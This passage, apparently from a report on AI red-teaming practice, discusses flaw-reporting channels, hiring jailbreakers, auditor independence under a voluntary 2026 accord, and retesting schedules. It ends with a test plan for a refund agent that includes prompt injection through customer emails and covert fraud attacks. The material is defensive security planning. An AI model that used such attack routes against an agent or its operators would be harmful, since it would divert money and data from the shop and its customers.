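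People who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so someone who reports it to a single developer may leave the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required questions that can send the same report to many developers and public databases. The FLARE-AI team tried early versions of the form with security researchers, but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Majumdar and colleagues suggest a centre that would forward reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, would receive any report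 about its Llama models.

### Hiring jailbreakers

A company can also recruit people who already attack models for fun. They have a record of success and know which attacks are circulating. A few newcomers are worth including too, as Yu and colleagues' experiment suggested.

A hobbyist hired as a tester gets a brief, a deadline and probably a confidentiality agreement. The company gets the hobbyist's skill, but these constraints may take away the freedom that made the hobbyist useful, and other hobbyists lose someone who used to share ideas. Letting testers spend part of the contract on attacks they choose themselves might preserve some of that freedom, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

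### Who the testers answer to

Testers who depend on the product team for their next contract have a reason to soften their findings. The DORA rules are meant to limit such conflicts. The staff who study likely attackers can't also help defend the bank during the test. If the same company supplies both these staff and the testers, the two groups must work separately. Significant banks must use outside testers every time. Other financial firms may use their own employees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. An official from a public authority takes part in every phase.

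American AI companies have accepted something much looser. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four parts:

- internal controls on dangerous capabilities and behaviour
- an internal team to check that the controls work
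- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems.

The companies have until December 31, 2026 to form the internal team and hire the auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for technical controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline to finish.

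Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who may audit, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. None of the commitments appears to require the auditor to attack a model. A company that paid someone to review its paperwork could claim to have complied, just like one that hired a team to spend months trying to break its safeguards.

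The auditors' question may also be too narrow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. But Meta said its support assistant had worked as intended during the Instagram hijackings. An auditor would have been more likely to find the flaw behind the hijackings by asking what an outsider could get the whole product to do.

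The board committee may be the most useful part for red teams, because it could let them report a serious flaw without going through the product team. That will help only if the committee is willing to delay a launch.

### Testing again after release

If updates introduce flaws at random times and only scheduled tests find them, a flaw will go unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between tests. That is 18 months if the tests are three years apart and about six and a half weeks if they are quarterly. An AI developer may replace its model several times in three years, so the banks' schedule would be too slow.

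Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. That is 12 times as often as the banks' tests, so each test will probably have to be smaller or rely more on automation. Developers also need to vary the attacks each quarter, since small changes in wording revived old jailbreaks of GPT-3.5. A standing bounty can help between tests.

### Why real motives aren't enough

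Simply opening a product to people who really want to break it may not reveal what the company or its customers need to know, because motivated attackers look for what benefits them.

Bounty hunters focus on what pays well, as Google found when it raised its top rewards. Google's AI bounty covers only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it lists, and it sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. A hunter therefore has little reason to spend a week checking whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in poor English. Some harms, such as a careless reply to somebody in distress, don't involve an attacker.

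Enthusiasts often want recognition, so they have a reason to announce a dramatic result before checking whether the model's answer is correct. They may also sincerely overrate what they have found, much as debaters came to believe the side they were assigned. Others keep their discoveries private, as Pliny the Liberator and one Discord group did. A company should reproduce an outsider's attack and have someone qualified check the output before deciding how serious the attack is.

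Malicious attackers have the strongest reason to keep a useful flaw secret. Paying them may not change that, if the extortionist in Anthropic's report really did collect bounties from two victims.

### Harms that need assigned specialists

The public can help test a model's filters, even on some dangerous subjects. Anthropic, for example, let the public attack its filters using questions about chemical weapons. But a developer can't safely give the public the model without its filters, or publish correct answers so that people can check their results. Assigned specialists still have to find out what a model knows about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether the instructions it gives would work.

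Sexual images of children need even tighter control. Creating or possessing such material can be a crime even when the purpose is to report a flaw, and few of the 12 reporting systems offered guidance on this. A company's legal safe harbour can't protect testers from prosecution, because it is only a promise that the company won't sue. The FLARE-AI form begins with a question about this material and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it. Testing for such material should be left to specialists working within legal limits, and Longpre and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments make those limits clear.

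Assigned testers are also the best choice for imitating a patient spy and for dull work that nobody would do for a prize, such as comparing hundreds of ordinary replies to check for unfair treatment.

### A test plan for a refund agent

Suppose an online furniture shop has an AI agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $300 without human approval. The shop might divide the testing like this.

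| Risk | Adversary | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a customer's email trigger a refund | AI model assigned to attack | Automated search on a copy of the agent before launch |
| A thief diverts refunds | Hired red team | Six weeks of covert attacks during a limited launch |
| An outsider finds a way to customers' data or money that the team missed | Paid-by-result attackers | Standing bounty from the full launch |
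| The agent unfairly refuses honest customers | Salaried testers, posing as customers | Matched refund requests before launch |
| Thieves invent new methods | Malicious attackers, whether the shop likes it or not | Fraud staff monitor refunds and investigate losses |

The attacking model works against a copy of the shop's agent that uses invented orders, so it can send thousands of messages without costing the shop a refund. It earns a high score only when the agent sends money to the wrong place, since rude replies are a separate problem. People check its successes and suggest kinds of attack it hasn't tried.

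The red team starts with the shop's records of past fraud. Its members play a thief who has taken over a customer's account and a customer who lies about damage, and they also try one method that doesn't appear in the records. Their goal is to get money by any route, including through the payment code around the agent, but they may send it only to cards the shop controls. One manager knows about the test, but the fraud staff don't. If the team hasn't got into a customer's account after two weeks, the manager gives it access to a dummy one, since a real thief might buy a stolen login. After its first success, the team keeps searching for other routes, because the shop needs to close every one.

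The bounty has to compete with what a dishonest finder could steal. If a method takes $300 from each of 50 orders a day, and the shop needs two days to notice, the flaw is worth $30,000 to a thief. A $1,000 bounty is small by comparison. But if the shop automatically holds refunds to new cards once they reach $3,000 in a day, the thief can get at most $6,000 in two days, which makes a legal $5,000 much more attractive. The bounty covers the login page and payment code as well as the agent, and the shop promises not to sue hunters who follow the rules.

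The salaried testers send requests that differ only in how fluently the customer writes. Suppose the agent approves 90% of the fluent requests and 80% of the others. If the agent actually treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time with 50 requests of each kind, but only about 0.5% of the time with 200 of each. The testers therefore need to hold 400 nearly identical conversations, which few hobbyists would volunteer to do.

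All findings go to the finance director, who can switch off automatic refunds without asking the team that built the agent. The automated search runs again every quarter and whenever the shop changes the model or the payment code. The red team returns once a year for a shorter test, using what the fraud staff have learned from real thieves since the last one.
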